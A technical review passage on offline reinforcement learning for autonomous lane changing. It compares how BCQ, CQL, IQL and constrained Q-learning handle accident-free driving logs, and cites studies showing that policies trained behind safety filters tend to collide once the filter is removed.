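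An, Moon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* that the lowest of N estimates is roughly their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation, so in offline learning the rule penalises actions on which the networks disagree. Networks usually disagree more about unrecorded actions, because there is no data to bring their estimates together. In the example, the policy would prefer the unsafe change until the estimate fell by 3.35, from 9.6 to 6.25. The table applies An and colleagues' formula to networks whose estimates average 9.6.

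| Number of networks | Penalty, in standard deviations | Standard deviation needed for a penalty of 3.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 1.1 |

Two networks would need a spread of 5.6, which is impossible if all their estimates lie between 0 and 10. An and colleagues got better results on several robot tasks by adding networks, but one task required 500. They traced the need for so many to networks whose estimates change in similar ways as the action changes, and so stay close together even for actions outside the data. Two lane-changing networks with the same design, trained on the same record of successful lane changes, could easily give estimates of 9.6 and 9.5, so taking the lower one would not help.

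More stable Q-values aren't necessarily accurate. When Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained policies to choose the actions on which 4 or 10 networks agreed most, the Q-values became stable, but the policies still strayed from the expert's actions and performed poorly. The Freiburg papers also describe taking the minimum only for the training targets, so the finished policy may not use it when choosing a manoeuvre.

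Even a large disagreement between the two networks would give no information about collisions, because it depends on how each network happened to extrapolate to actions missing from the data, and neither was trained on any crashes. The penalty would be just as large for a harmless manoeuvre that the logging controller rarely tried.

### When plain Q-learning works

The Freiburg data avoid the worst of these conditions because the policy has only three actions and the logging controller changed lanes at random. Kumar and colleagues found that plain TD3 often does well on data from a random policy, since every action is then equally common. On two small robot tasks, even DDPG learned successfully from 5,000 random steps. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, a 2021 study, found that offline DQN needs varied data even when the recorded behaviour is nearly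 optimal, and that adding coverage improved its performance in every environment tested.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that random data cover actions well only in the states that a random policy can reach. This is a serious problem in many robot tasks, because a robot that moves at random soon falls over. It matters less on the Freiburg ring, where a separate controller handles the speed and the safety module prevents crashes, so the car can keep changing lanes at random for hours.

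Huegle and colleagues also tested how well their network extrapolates. They trained DeepSet-Q on a second set of 500,000 transitions, none with more than six surrounding cars. With 90 vehicles on the ring, about 14 are within sensor range on average, but the score fell only from 126.7 to 117.1. With 30 vehicles it hardly changed, from 215.5 to 213.9. The convolutional network's score fell more, from 203.2 to 179.6 with 30 vehicles. Some extrapolation is therefore harmless, and how much depends partly on the network's design. But the safety module was also on in these tests, so they show how extrapolation affects speed rather than danger.

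The game Pong was one of the easy cases for Ostrovski and colleagues, who note that it has only three actions and that in many states the choice has no irreversible consequences. Much of motorway driving is similar. A pointless lane change carries a penalty of 0.01 and wastes a little time, but the car can move back. Changing into an occupied lane is irreversible, and a log of executed actions contains no such cases. If the log instead stores a random driver's requests, including the blocked ones, the estimate of 9.6 falls to about 6.24. The values of the unsafe request and of keeping the lane then differ by only 0.01.

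A developer can check for this error without driving by taking a stored scene with a free left lane, moving the follower closer in the network's input, and plotting the Q-value of changing left. If the value stays near 9.6 as the gap shrinks from 60 m to zero, the network has learned that overtaking earns reward but not that it requires a gap.

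## Choosing a learning rule for data without accidents

A log recorded with the safety module on contains no accidents, so a learner can't discover from it that a blocked lane change is dangerous. Three of the four families of learning rule below address this with pessimism, which means deliberately undervaluing or avoiding actions with little support in the data. The fourth uses action masking, in which a separate check removes unsafe actions from the set the policy may choose or learn from.

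The earlier example of a tight gap shows how they differ. Ordinary Q-learning assigns a value of 9.6 to changing lanes to the left, which was never recorded there, while keeping the lane has a true value of 6.25. This makes staying in the lane one decision earlier appear to be worth 9.3, so the car stays instead of moving right, which is worth 8.1.

### Staying near the recorded actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) in their 2018 paper on extrapolation error. The version for a short list of actions trains a second network, G, to predict how often the logging controller took each action in a given state. The update then ignores actions that are much rarer than the most common one:

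y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ with G(a′ | s′) ≥ 0.3 · max G(a | s′)

Here y is the target for the Q-value of the recorded action, and 0.3 is a threshold the developer can change. In the tight gap, G should give the left change a probability near zero, so the update uses 6.25 instead of 9.6. The value of staying in the lane one decision earlier falls from 9.3 to 6.25, and the car moves right.

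When actions are continuous, as with steering, BCQ can't compare every possible action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Safety and Exploration Enhancement* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how a generative network proposes several actions similar to the recorded ones, a second network adjusts each slightly, and the policy picks the one with the highest Q-value.

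The rule filters actions by how common they are, which has little to do with how safe they are. If a cautious controller changes left in 5% of the states where overtaking would help and keeps its lane in the other 95%, the left change is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%, as common as keeping the lane. With a threshold of 0.3, BCQ never overtakes. If the log instead contains requests from a driver that chooses at random among the three actions, all three are equally common in every state, including the tight gap, so BCQ removes none of them and becomes ordinary Q-learning.

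Shi and colleagues encountered the first problem in a highway and parking simulator, using data from a partly trained reinforcement learner. BCQ explored only a small range of states and actions. Adding learnable noise to the adjusting network widened the range, but the car then often came within 5 m of other cars on the highway. They had to add a separate stability term to the training loss to keep it further from them.

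### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but adds a penalty to the training loss. With half the squared error as the usual term, the loss for a recorded action a is

w · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ · (Q(s, a) − y)²

The sum runs over all actions, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so training lowers the Q-value of whichever action looks best and raises that of the recorded one. If only keeping the lane and changing left are possible in the tight gap, the left change accounts for 97% of the sum, and the penalty lowers its Q-value far more than the other. The data contain no left change there that would raise its estimate, so the estimate keeps falling until it is well below 6.25.

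Where the log does contain an action, the penalty reaches a balance with the data. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero, with fixed targets and a separate table entry for each value, gives

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − w · [ p(a | s) / b(a | s) − 1 ]

where b is the action's share of the recordings in that state and p is its share of the sum in the loss. Take the first lane-change example, in which changing left is worth 9.74 and keeping the lane 9.52. If the controller changed left in 5% of cases, any w above about 0.023 reverses the order and the car stays behind the slow vehicle. If the controller took both actions equally often, the order survives any w.

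But the penalty also shrinks differences in value between equally common actions, dividing small ones by about 1 + w. This matters for a log of requests, where a blocked left lane change is worth only 0.01 less than keeping the lane. The margin falls to 0.005 with w = 1 and to less than 0.001 with w = 10. A rule designed for caution can therefore further weaken the policy's incentive to avoid a blocked manoeuvre.

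### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks the network for the value of an action missing from the log. It trains an additional network V(s) to estimate how well the better recorded actions turn out in each state, and uses it in place of the maximum:

y = r + γ · V(s′)

V minimises a squared error weighted by η when the recorded action's Q-value is above V and by 1 − η when it is below. At η = 0.5, V is the average Q-value of the recorded actions, and as η approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q-value among them. If 5% of the recorded actions have a Q-value of 9.74 and the rest have 9.52, V is 9.53 at η = 0.5, 9.59 at 0.9 and 9.70 at 0.99. None of these calculations uses the estimate of 9.6 for the unrecorded left change in the tight gap.

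The policy then learns by weighted imitation. Each recorded action counts in proportion to

exp( β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

so actions that turned out better than usual count for more. With β = 3 and η = 0.9, the controller that changed left 5% of the time yields a policy that does so about 9% of the time. If it had changed left half the time, the policy would do so 66% of the time.

This causes a problem with logs of requests. In the tight gap, a random driver requests the left change a third of the time, and the change's value of 6.24 is almost the same as the 6.25 for keeping the lane. IQL gives both actions nearly equal weight, so a policy that samples its actions would keep requesting the blocked change about a third of the time. Always taking the most probable action avoids this only if the network preserves the small difference.

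### Masking unsafe actions inside the update

Constrained Q-learning, from the Freiburg group itself, uses information that isn't in the recordings. A planner determines the set of safe actions S(s′) in each stored next state, and the update takes its maximum over that set:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ], over a′ in S(s′)

The finished policy also chooses only from the safe set. Training with the ordinary update and applying the mask only when the car drives is simpler, but Kalweit and colleagues prove with a small counterexample that it can produce a worse policy.

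The example is a tree of decisions with no reward until the end. At an early fork, the policy chooses between an upper and a lower branch. The lower branch leads safely to a reward of 2. The upper branch forks again, into a path through an unsafe state that earns 3 and a safe path that earns 1.

| Method | Learned value of the upper branch | Learned value of the lower branch | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
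| No mask | 3 | 2 | 3, through the unsafe state |
| Mask only at execution | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mask in the update | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With the mask only at execution, the policy takes the upper branch because that branch has an estimated value of 3. Both branches are safe at the first fork, so the mask doesn't intervene there. At the second fork, the mask removes the path worth 3 and leaves only the one worth 1. When the mask is included in the update, the upper branch is valued at 1 at the first fork, so the policy takes the lower branch.

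The car waiting behind the slow vehicle makes the same mistake. It stays in its lane because the estimated value of waiting includes the reward for overtaking through a gap on the left, but the module will block that lane change. Masking the lane change in the update reduces the value of waiting from 9.3 to 6.25, and the car moves right.

Kalweit and colleagues also tested larger trees with up to ten tempting but unsafe branches. They compared the masked update with ordinary Q-learning given an infinite penalty for entering an unsafe state. The masked update found the best path with 25% fewer samples on trees with one such branch, and up to 90% fewer on trees with ten. Some of this advantage comes from giving the masked learner the unsafe states beforehand, while ordinary Q-learning has to visit them.

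### The lane-changing comparison in SUMO

For the driving test, Kalweit and colleagues trained every method on the same 500,000 transitions, recorded while a car in SUMO took random actions. The policies had to obey three rules. They could change lanes only if a planner classified the change as safe, had to move right when there was at least ten seconds of free road ahead in their own lane and the lane to the right, and could make at most two lane changes in ten seconds. The group ran each method ten times in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles.

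The policy with masking only at execution stayed in its starting lane in all ten runs. Constrained Q-learning was the only method that met every rule at every step, and it also drove fast. The researchers tried 50 random settings of a reward that penalized breaking the rules, and 50 of a training loss that did the same. None of these policies drove fast without breaking many rules.

The result does not extend to DeepSet-Q, which also relied on a check that operated only while it drove but still changed lanes well enough to beat SUMO's own driver. The limit on lane changes may explain the difference. The reward in the 2020 study has no lane-change penalty, so a policy trained without the limit may predict many lane changes. If it predicts more than two, the mask forbids even the first. All the policies also drove with the safety check active, so the comparison measures speed and compliance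 with the other two rules, but not collision risk.

A mask excludes unsafe actions only if its planner identifies them correctly. Kalweit and colleagues' planner predicts traffic by assuming constant speeds, and it always classifies driving straight on as safe, which is wrong if another car has just cut in. The mask also does not remove extrapolation error for actions that the planner allows but that are missing from the log.

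The same method can learn from human driving. The group cut the highD motorway recordings into about 20,000 transitions with 5,000 lane changes. In SUMO tests with 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, the resulting policy matched the one trained on simulated data, but it did worse with 50 or more.

### The survival instinct

Pessimism can make a policy safe even when the reward has no safety term. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true reward. Many of the policies still performed well and avoided failure. The researchers attribute this to a "survival instinct", an incentive to stay in situations the data cover.

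Suppose every recorded reward is 0, and a pessimistic rule assigns a value of −10 to anything outside the data. A robot that walks forever within the recorded situations earns 0. If the researchers stopped a recording because the robot was about to fall, there is no data on what came next, so that point is worth −10. With γ = 0.9, the state five decisions earlier is worth −10 × 0.9⁵, or about −5.9. The learner therefore favors actions from long recordings, in which the robot stayed upright.

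Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a constrained problem. It maximises whatever reward the log contains, subject to never taking a state-action pair that the data lack. Good performance under a wrong reward then requires three conditions:

- The data cover the best policy. In the terms used earlier, the coverage ratio C is finite for that policy.
- The learning rule is pessimistic enough. Li and colleagues prove this for eight or so algorithms, including one that prunes rare actions much as BCQ does, but not for CQL or IQL.
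- The data have a positive bias, which means that every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem also earns close to the best true reward, whichever of the wrong rewards it trained on.

Safety alone requires a weaker condition than a positive bias. If the data cover only safe states, and at least one safe policy can stay within the data, then a sufficiently pessimistic learner visits only safe states with high probability. This result matters for driving logs because it doesn't require them to contain any accidents.

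The experiments involved about 16,000 trained policies. The table gives average scores on simulated walking robots, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. ATAC is one of the methods the proof covers. "Single policy" means the recordings come from one half-trained policy, and "varied" means they come from a learner's whole training up to that level.

| Data | Method | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
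|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single policy | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, single policy | IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper, single policy | CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, varied | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, varied | CQL | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Walker, single policy | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

The policy that recorded the first Hopper dataset scored 44.3 and stayed up for 457 of 1,000 steps on average. ATAC trained with a reward of zero stayed up for nearly all 1,000. The effect weakens with varied data, which offers more ways to stay within the recordings, including bad ones. It largely disappears for a third robot whose recordings all have the same length. CQL, the most popular of these methods in driving research, benefits least reliably.

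Two details of the method make the results look better than they are. Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls before training on wrong rewards, because otherwise falling would have counted as staying within the data. They also chose each method's settings by comparing policies' true scores in the simulator, so the true reward still had some influence.

A separate test on 16 simulated navigation datasets addresses safety more directly. The researchers deleted every transition with a safety violation and trained two pessimistic methods on the rest. ATAC kept its total violations under the benchmark's limit on 9 tasks, and the other method did so on 6. The best specialised safety method for each task, trained on all the data including the violations, stayed under the limit on 7. But the limit allows a total cost of about 34 per run, and on the hardest tasks both pessimistic methods reached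 several times that.

### Whether driving logs meet the conditions

A log of executed actions from the Freiburg setup nearly meets the conditions for safety. If SUMO's collision file is empty, every recorded state is collision-free, and the log covers a safe policy, which is to keep the lane with a car-following controller. A pessimistic learning rule could then compensate for the missing collision term in the Freiburg reward. DeepSet-Q doesn't do this because plain Q-learning isn't pessimistic.

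The data doesn't meet the conditions for learning good driving from a wrong reward. The safety module blocks a dangerous lane change and lets the trip continue, so dangerous trips aren't shorter than safe ones. With a reward of zero, a policy that changed lanes at random would fully satisfy the constraint, so the speed reward still has to be right.

The boundary of the data is also hard to identify in practice. The proof treats a state-action pair as either present or absent, but in continuous traffic almost no exact state occurs twice. A network has to recognise that a left change with a 30 m gap is outside the data, even though the same change with a 49 m gap is inside. Some changes into short gaps are logged as successes because the follower was already braking, which the policy's input doesn't show.

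Pessimism fails on logs of requests for another reason. The dangerous requests are in the data with harmless outcomes, so pessimism doesn't discourage them. Such requests do no damage while the module is on, but can end in a crash without it.

Mirchevska and colleagues' 2022 policy learned to avoid other cars only when its data included simulated crashes. But a pessimistic rule automatically avoids only what is missing from the data, so once crashes are added, they need a penalty. The worst log contains crashes without labels, such as SUMO's teleports.

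### Why learned safety costs need violations

Many safe reinforcement learning methods keep safety separate from the reward. Each transition has a cost c, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the learner estimates the total future cost of each action:

C(s, a) ← c + γ · C(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action the policy would take next. The policy then maximises reward while keeping C below a limit.

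If every recorded cost is zero, the estimate C = 0 for every action in every state fits the data perfectly, because 0 = 0 + γ · 0. More data of the same kind don't change this, and cutting in front of a lorry gets the same estimated cost as staying in the lane. Methods that use such an estimate often subtract a weighted cost from the reward and raise the weight while the estimated cost exceeds a limit. Here the estimate never exceeds the limit, so the weight falls to zero and the policy is trained on the reward alone.

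Some methods avoid this by assigning a high cost to actions outside the data. That can work, but the policy's caution then comes from pessimism about those actions, and the cost labels contribute nothing. The standard benchmark for cost-based methods contains both safe and unsafe behaviour, so results on it don't carry over to a log without accidents.

A developer can instead define the cost by something that does occur in the log. Overrides are one candidate if the log stores requests. Time to collision is another, and *From Imitation to Optimization* uses it in a reward penalty that grows as the time to a collision with the car ahead drops below 2.5 seconds. The learner then receives a warning signal from ordinary driving. It still has to extrapolate from near misses to crashes, and the safety module limits which near misses the log contains.

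### Evidence from rule-based drivers

Data from hand-written controllers is known to be difficult for offline learning. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a widely used set of benchmarks, includes such data for two reasons. A controller with fixed rules produces narrow data, which can make Q-values diverge. The controller may also store information that the learner's state leaves out, such as which waypoint it last passed. In that case, BCQ's network G, which predicts actions from the current state alone, models the controller's behavior incorrectly.

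D4RL includes traffic datasets from Flow, the framework for training policies in SUMO. The logging controller for these datasets is a mathematical model of human driving. The datasets are of limited use for lane changing. Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024) point out in *AD4RL* that the tasks involve only acceleration, and they criticise the assumption that safety modules can prevent every accident.

Lee and colleagues made 19 datasets of about a million transitions each, covering a highway, a road that loses lanes and a road with slow cars to overtake. Three come from a rule-based controller that combines a standard car-following model with LC2013, SUMO's lane-change model. One contains human driving on the US 101 highway, and a reinforcement learner produced the other 15. The reward includes penalties for accidents and short distances. The table gives average scores over five training runs, with the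 reported confidence intervals.

| Data | Imitation | BCQ | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, rule-based | 981 ± 478 | 798 ± 227 | 766 ± 251 | 1,146 ± 270 |
| Lane reduction, rule-based | 1,161 ± 91 | 1,450 ± 177 | 470 ± 71 | 1,444 ± 175 |
| Overtaking, rule-based | 863 ± 167 | 1,391 ± 250 | 1,082 ± 179 | 1,105 ± 291 |
| Highway, human | 1,202 ± 217 | 1,502 ± 101 | 1,261 ± 134 | 1,262 ± 156 |

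This is the most direct comparison of the pessimistic rules on data from a rule-based driver. IQL scored higher than imitation in all three rule-based cases, and BCQ did so in two, though several of the intervals overlap. CQL scored lower than imitation in two cases, and on the lane-reduction road it scored less than half as much as imitation. That fits the calculation above, in which even a small penalty suppresses manoeuvres that a cautious controller seldom makes.

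The scores combine speed, spacing and accidents, and Lee and colleagues don't report collisions separately, so a fast policy with occasional crashes could outrank a slow and safe one. It is also hard to tell from the scores how a policy drives. A method with many Q-networks got the highest score on the rule-based highway data, 1,245, but on the overtaking road it scored 946 with each of the six datasets. Since that score didn't depend on the data, the policy may simply have been staying in its lane.

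### Evidence from human drivers

The strongest driving result for CQL comes from human data. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) trained imitation and CQL policies with the same network design on recordings of roughly 200,000 nine-second Waymo scenarios. In 1,000 new scenarios, the CQL policy succeeded in 54.4% and collided in 4.1%, compared with 17.3% and 31.1% for the best imitation policy.

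The gap is large, but the study doesn't isolate its cause. CQL differs from imitation both in using a reward and in being pessimistic, and the study doesn't compare it with plain Q-learning, BCQ or IQL. Both policies also received as input ten points along the route the human driver took. CQL still failed in nearly half the scenarios, mostly without colliding.

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, identified a weakness that BCQ, CQL and IQL share. These rules check whether the data support the car's own action, but an action can be common in the data even if the data don't support its combination with what the other drivers are doing.

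Suppose that in similar scenes the car moved left half the time and kept its lane half the time. When it moved left, the follower in the left lane kept accelerating in only 1% of cases. When it stayed, the follower did so in 50%. Now take a recorded scene in which the car stayed and the follower accelerated, and ask how well the data would support moving left instead. Selim and colleagues split the loss of support into two parts:

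log [ p(e, o | s) / p(ê, o | s) ] = log [ p(e | s) / p(ê | s) ] + log [ p(o | s, e) / p(o | s, ê) ]

Here e is the car's recorded path, ê is the path the policy proposes, and o is the recorded paths of the other vehicles. The first term on the right is log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, so a rule that considers only the car's own action gives no warning. The second term is log(0.5 / 0.01), or about 3.9, which is a strong warning.

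Estimating these probabilities directly would be very hard, so the researchers train two classifiers. One learns to distinguish recorded combinations of paths from those that include the policy's proposals, and the other does the same using only the car's own path. The difference between their scores gives the second part. The policy then maximises a cautious Q-value, minus a penalty for each part that exceeds a tolerance. It also learns to imitate the recorded driving, which keeps it near the data.

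They tested the method on nuPlan, a benchmark based on human driving, against imitation and offline reinforcement learning without the interaction penalty, using the same network and data for all three. On the hard test set with traffic that reacts to the car, the new method scored 72.9 out of 100, offline learning 70.1 and imitation 68.2. On a random test set, the scores were 86.3, 83.0 and 82.7, in the same order. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths, the new method lost its advantage on the hard set, where the scores were 78.3, 78.8 and 78.4.

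One would expect an advantage in reactive traffic if the method captures interaction. But the averages come from ten checkpoints during training, so they are little help in estimating how much results vary between training runs. The group also used the policy to drive a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, but reports only qualitative results.

The idea fits Freiburg-type data well because SUMO allows some short gaps only when the follower is already braking. A joint rule could learn that the lane change and the braking occur together. It could also be too cautious, because it assesses a proposed lane change against the path the other driver took when the car stayed in its lane, and so can't distinguish a driver who would have made room from one who wouldn't.

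### What speaks for each choice

Constrained Q-learning suits the Freiburg setup best if the developer has a planner that can check any stored state. Of the four rules, only this one uses knowledge of danger from outside the log, and it works whether the log stores requests or executed actions. Its value estimates also account for manoeuvres the car won't be able to carry out. The planner should be at least as strict as the module in the car, or the policy will again rely on gaps it can't use.

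Without such a planner, IQL is a sensible first choice for learning from the executed actions of a rule-based driver. Its results relative to imitation are the most consistent on the AD4RL rule-based data, and unrecorded actions can't distort its training. The controller must make useful manoeuvres fairly often, because IQL only changes how frequently the policy repeats each of the controller's actions. IQL is a poor choice when the log contains random requests and overrides carry no penalty.

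BCQ did about as well as IQL on that benchmark, and a developer can inspect it directly. For any stored scene, the developer can use the network G and the threshold to see which actions the policy can choose from. If the controller seldom overtakes, a threshold that is too high could exclude overtaking.

CQL has the best result on human driving and is easy to add to an existing Q-network such as DeepSet-Q, since only the loss changes. On narrow controller data, its penalty can stop the policy from overtaking at all, so CQL is better suited to logs in which every action is common. The developer should try several penalty strengths in the simulator and count lane changes as well as collisions, because a policy that never leaves its lane can look safe from its collision count alone.

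Masking and pessimism also address different errors, so a developer can combine them. The mask excludes manoeuvres that the planner classifies as dangerous from the maximum, and pessimism penalises those that the planner allows but the log rarely contains. None of the driving studies above tests this combination on a rule-based driver's data.

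## How the policy behaves when conditions change

Whatever the learning rule, the finished policy will drive in conditions that differ from those in the log. Its own choices take the car into situations the logging controller rarely met. The traffic or sensors may differ from those in the simulator, and someone may remove, replace or reconfigure the safety module. Any of these changes can make the policy drive worse, so developers have to vary them one at a time to find the cause.

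### Situations the policy creates

A learned policy seeks states with high estimated values, so it can spend far more time in some states than a controller that moves randomly among all the states it can reach. In the earlier tight-gap example, the policy overrates a left lane change and waits behind a slow car for the chance to make it. It can wait for as long as the gap stays tight. If the right lane is free, a controller that picks among the three actions at random has a one-in-three chance of moving right at each decision, so the chance that it is still waiting after a minute, or 30 decisions, is (2/3)³⁰, about 1 in 190,000. The training data includes these scenes, but because the policy spends more time in them than the controller did, an error in their Q-values affects more of its driving.

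Training is meant to cause some of this shift. In the fast-lane study by Huegle and colleagues, the extra lanes run beside only half of the ring. The learned policy spent 39% of its driving time in them, which is nearly four-fifths of the time they were available if the car's speed was similar all the way round.

The logging controller changed lanes at random, so the training data probably contains plenty of fast-lane driving. If the controller spent equal time in each of four lanes along those stretches, about 12.5% of the transitions come from a fast lane, roughly a third of the policy's share. This is a mild shift, but it would have been much larger if the data had come from SUMO's LC2013, which rarely used these lanes.

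The data may contain fewer examples from the end of each fast lane, where a car that has not merged must stop and wait for a gap, than the average share suggests. A random driver often leaves the lane by chance before reaching the end, but a policy that stays in the lane as long as possible will get there more often. Huegle and colleagues report the return and the time spent in the fast lanes, but not how often the policy merged late.

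A second SUMO study suggests how large the shift could be with a cautious logging controller. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) compared a Q-learning policy with SUMO's default driver in one-minute scenarios. When the slow cars drove at 16 m/s, the policy changed lanes 2.02 times per scenario and SUMO's driver 0.33 times. A log from SUMO's driver would therefore contain about a sixth as many lane changes as the policy makes. This policy learned by driving, so its data changed along with its behaviour, whereas an offline learner has only the log.

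### Denser traffic, more lanes and noisy sensors

A Q-value is an average over what followed an action in the recorded traffic, so it can be wrong in different traffic even if the data covered the action well. In the first lane-change example, moving left is worth 9.74 because the free lane lets the car reach 24 m/s. If the left lane also moves at 18 m/s, the change is worth only 7.49, against 7.5 for staying. A policy that still estimates 9.74 changes lanes without gaining speed, but loses only 0.01. Mistakes about speed often lead to losses this small, so a policy can make many of them without a large fall in its return.

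The main generalisation test of DeepSet-Q is consistent with this. Huegle and colleagues trained four kinds of network on scenes with at most six surrounding vehicles and tested them at all traffic densities. The table shows how much return each network lost compared with training on the full range of scenes. With 90 vehicles on the ring, for example, the convolutional network's return fell from 123.9 to 106.6, or 14%.

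| Network | 30 vehicles | 50 vehicles | 70 vehicles | 90 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 0.7% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed grid of up to 20 cars | 7.1% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| Convolutional network | 11.6% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 14.0% |
| Set2Set, a recurrent network | 9.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |

Deep Sets kept the highest return at every density. Its return fell steadily as the traffic became less like the training data, and with 90 vehicles two of the other networks lost a smaller share of theirs. Its advantage in generalising is therefore clearest in light and medium traffic.

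Huegle and colleagues also tested policies trained on three lanes on a five-lane road. The network receives each surrounding car's lane relative to that of the car it controls. This value ranges from −2 to 2 on three lanes and from −4 to 4 on five, so some of the values never appeared in training. Deep Sets performed better than the convolutional network in heavy traffic. They suspect the reason is that the convolutional network's grid covers only two lanes on either side of the car, so it misses the far side of the road when the car is in an outer lane. The five-lane test was easier in one way, because the same number of vehicles had two more lanes to spread over.

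In a third test, the researchers added two levels of random error to the distances and relative speeds of the surrounding cars, and the return fell only slightly. They assumed that the car always identifies other cars' lanes correctly. SUMO's own checks presumably still used the true positions, but in a real car the policy and the safety module may depend on the same faulty sensors.

All of these tests measured a speed-based return with the safety module on. If the policy requested twice as many dangerous lane changes in unfamiliar traffic, the module would block them, and the results would show only a small loss of time. Counting the module's overrides in each test would have shown whether this happened.

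Makantasis and colleagues ran a test that could reveal unsafe driving. They used a simpler simulator, in which the other cars hold their speed and lane, and added errors of up to 15% to the measured positions. During training, a new vehicle entered the road every two seconds. The table shows how many of 100 scenarios ended in a collision.

| A vehicle enters every | No error | ±5% | ±10% | ±15% |
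|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 seconds, as in training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 second | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The counts are small, but all the collisions occurred at the training density or above. Doubling the density did more harm than any measurement error. Unusual behaviour by other drivers can do much more harm than either. In the calibrated SUMO traffic described earlier, an emergency stop by a car ahead raised the collision rates of two learned policies to about 24%.

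### Removing the module after training

A policy trained on requested actions has learned that a blocked lane change is worth 0.01 less than keeping the lane. For a policy trained on executed actions, the estimate of this value is only a guess. Neither value accounts for crashes. The Freiburg policy makes 1,800 decisions an hour. If 1% of them occur beside a dangerously short gap and the policy requests the lane change in 10% of those cases, it makes 1.8 dangerous requests an hour, which nobody would notice while the safety module is on.

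Huegle and colleagues do not report a test without the safety module, but Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) at the Technical University of Munich ran one on a similar task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. They used highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways, to train policies that chose whether to change lanes on the way to a goal area. The reward included a penalty of 100 for a collision. Half of the policies trained with a safety layer that removed unsafe actions. The researchers then tested a plain network and a recurrent one with a memory of earlier moments.

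| Training | Network | Collisions without the layer | Collisions with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the layer | Plain | 27% | 0% |
| With the layer | Recurrent | 23% | 0% |
| Without the layer | Plain | 0.8% | 0% |
| Without the layer | Recurrent | 1.3% | 0% |

Policies trained with the safety layer collided about twenty times as often once it was removed. They also reached the goal less often than policies trained without it, by 25% for the recurrent network and 62% for the plain network. Krasowski and colleagues explain that these policies had never experienced a dangerous situation and the penalty for it. Their reward included a collision penalty, but the layer kept it from ever being applied.

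In a longer version of their study, *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), Makantasis and colleagues instead switched off SUMO's protection for the learning car and left it on for all the others, so any collision was the learner's fault. The reward penalised collisions heavily, and a simple mask removed only lane changes that would cause an immediate crash. The finished policy collided in 2% of scenarios when the simulated drivers around it were perfect, and in 3% to 4% when they were imperfect.

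The researchers then added safety rules that the policy had not trained with. The car must brake if it closes in too fast on the car ahead, and it may not change lanes in front of a faster car. With these rules, the policy had no collisions in any of the settings, each tested in 100 one-minute scenarios, and its average speed fell by at most 0.17 m/s. A policy that has learned to avoid most crashes seldom needs the rules, so they barely slow it down. Makantasis and colleagues also tested position errors of up to 10%, rain, and traffic with trucks, buses and motorcycles, again without a collision. The rules were on in all of those tests, so the results are evidence about the policy and the rules together.

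Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found the same dependence in robots. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. Their filter changed any velocity that would take the robot too close to an obstacle, and some policies also lost reward whenever the filter acted. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
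|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained with no protection. Adding the penalty removed most of this dependence on the filter. The penalty alone worked nearly as well as the two together, so the filter's main benefit was preventing accidents during training.

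*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, reports the test closest to learning from a log of executed actions. The researchers trained teams of three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles while a central filter corrected their actions. They compared IQL, which learned only from the executed actions, with soft actor-critic, a common method that also estimates the value of actions it has not tried. With the filter removed, soft actor-critic had a collision in 98.3% of episodes and IQL in 8.0%. This supports the earlier argument for IQL on such logs, but only in familiar conditions. With 16 robots and two obstacles in the same space, both methods had a collision in every episode, because the filter had kept crowded near-collisions out of the data.

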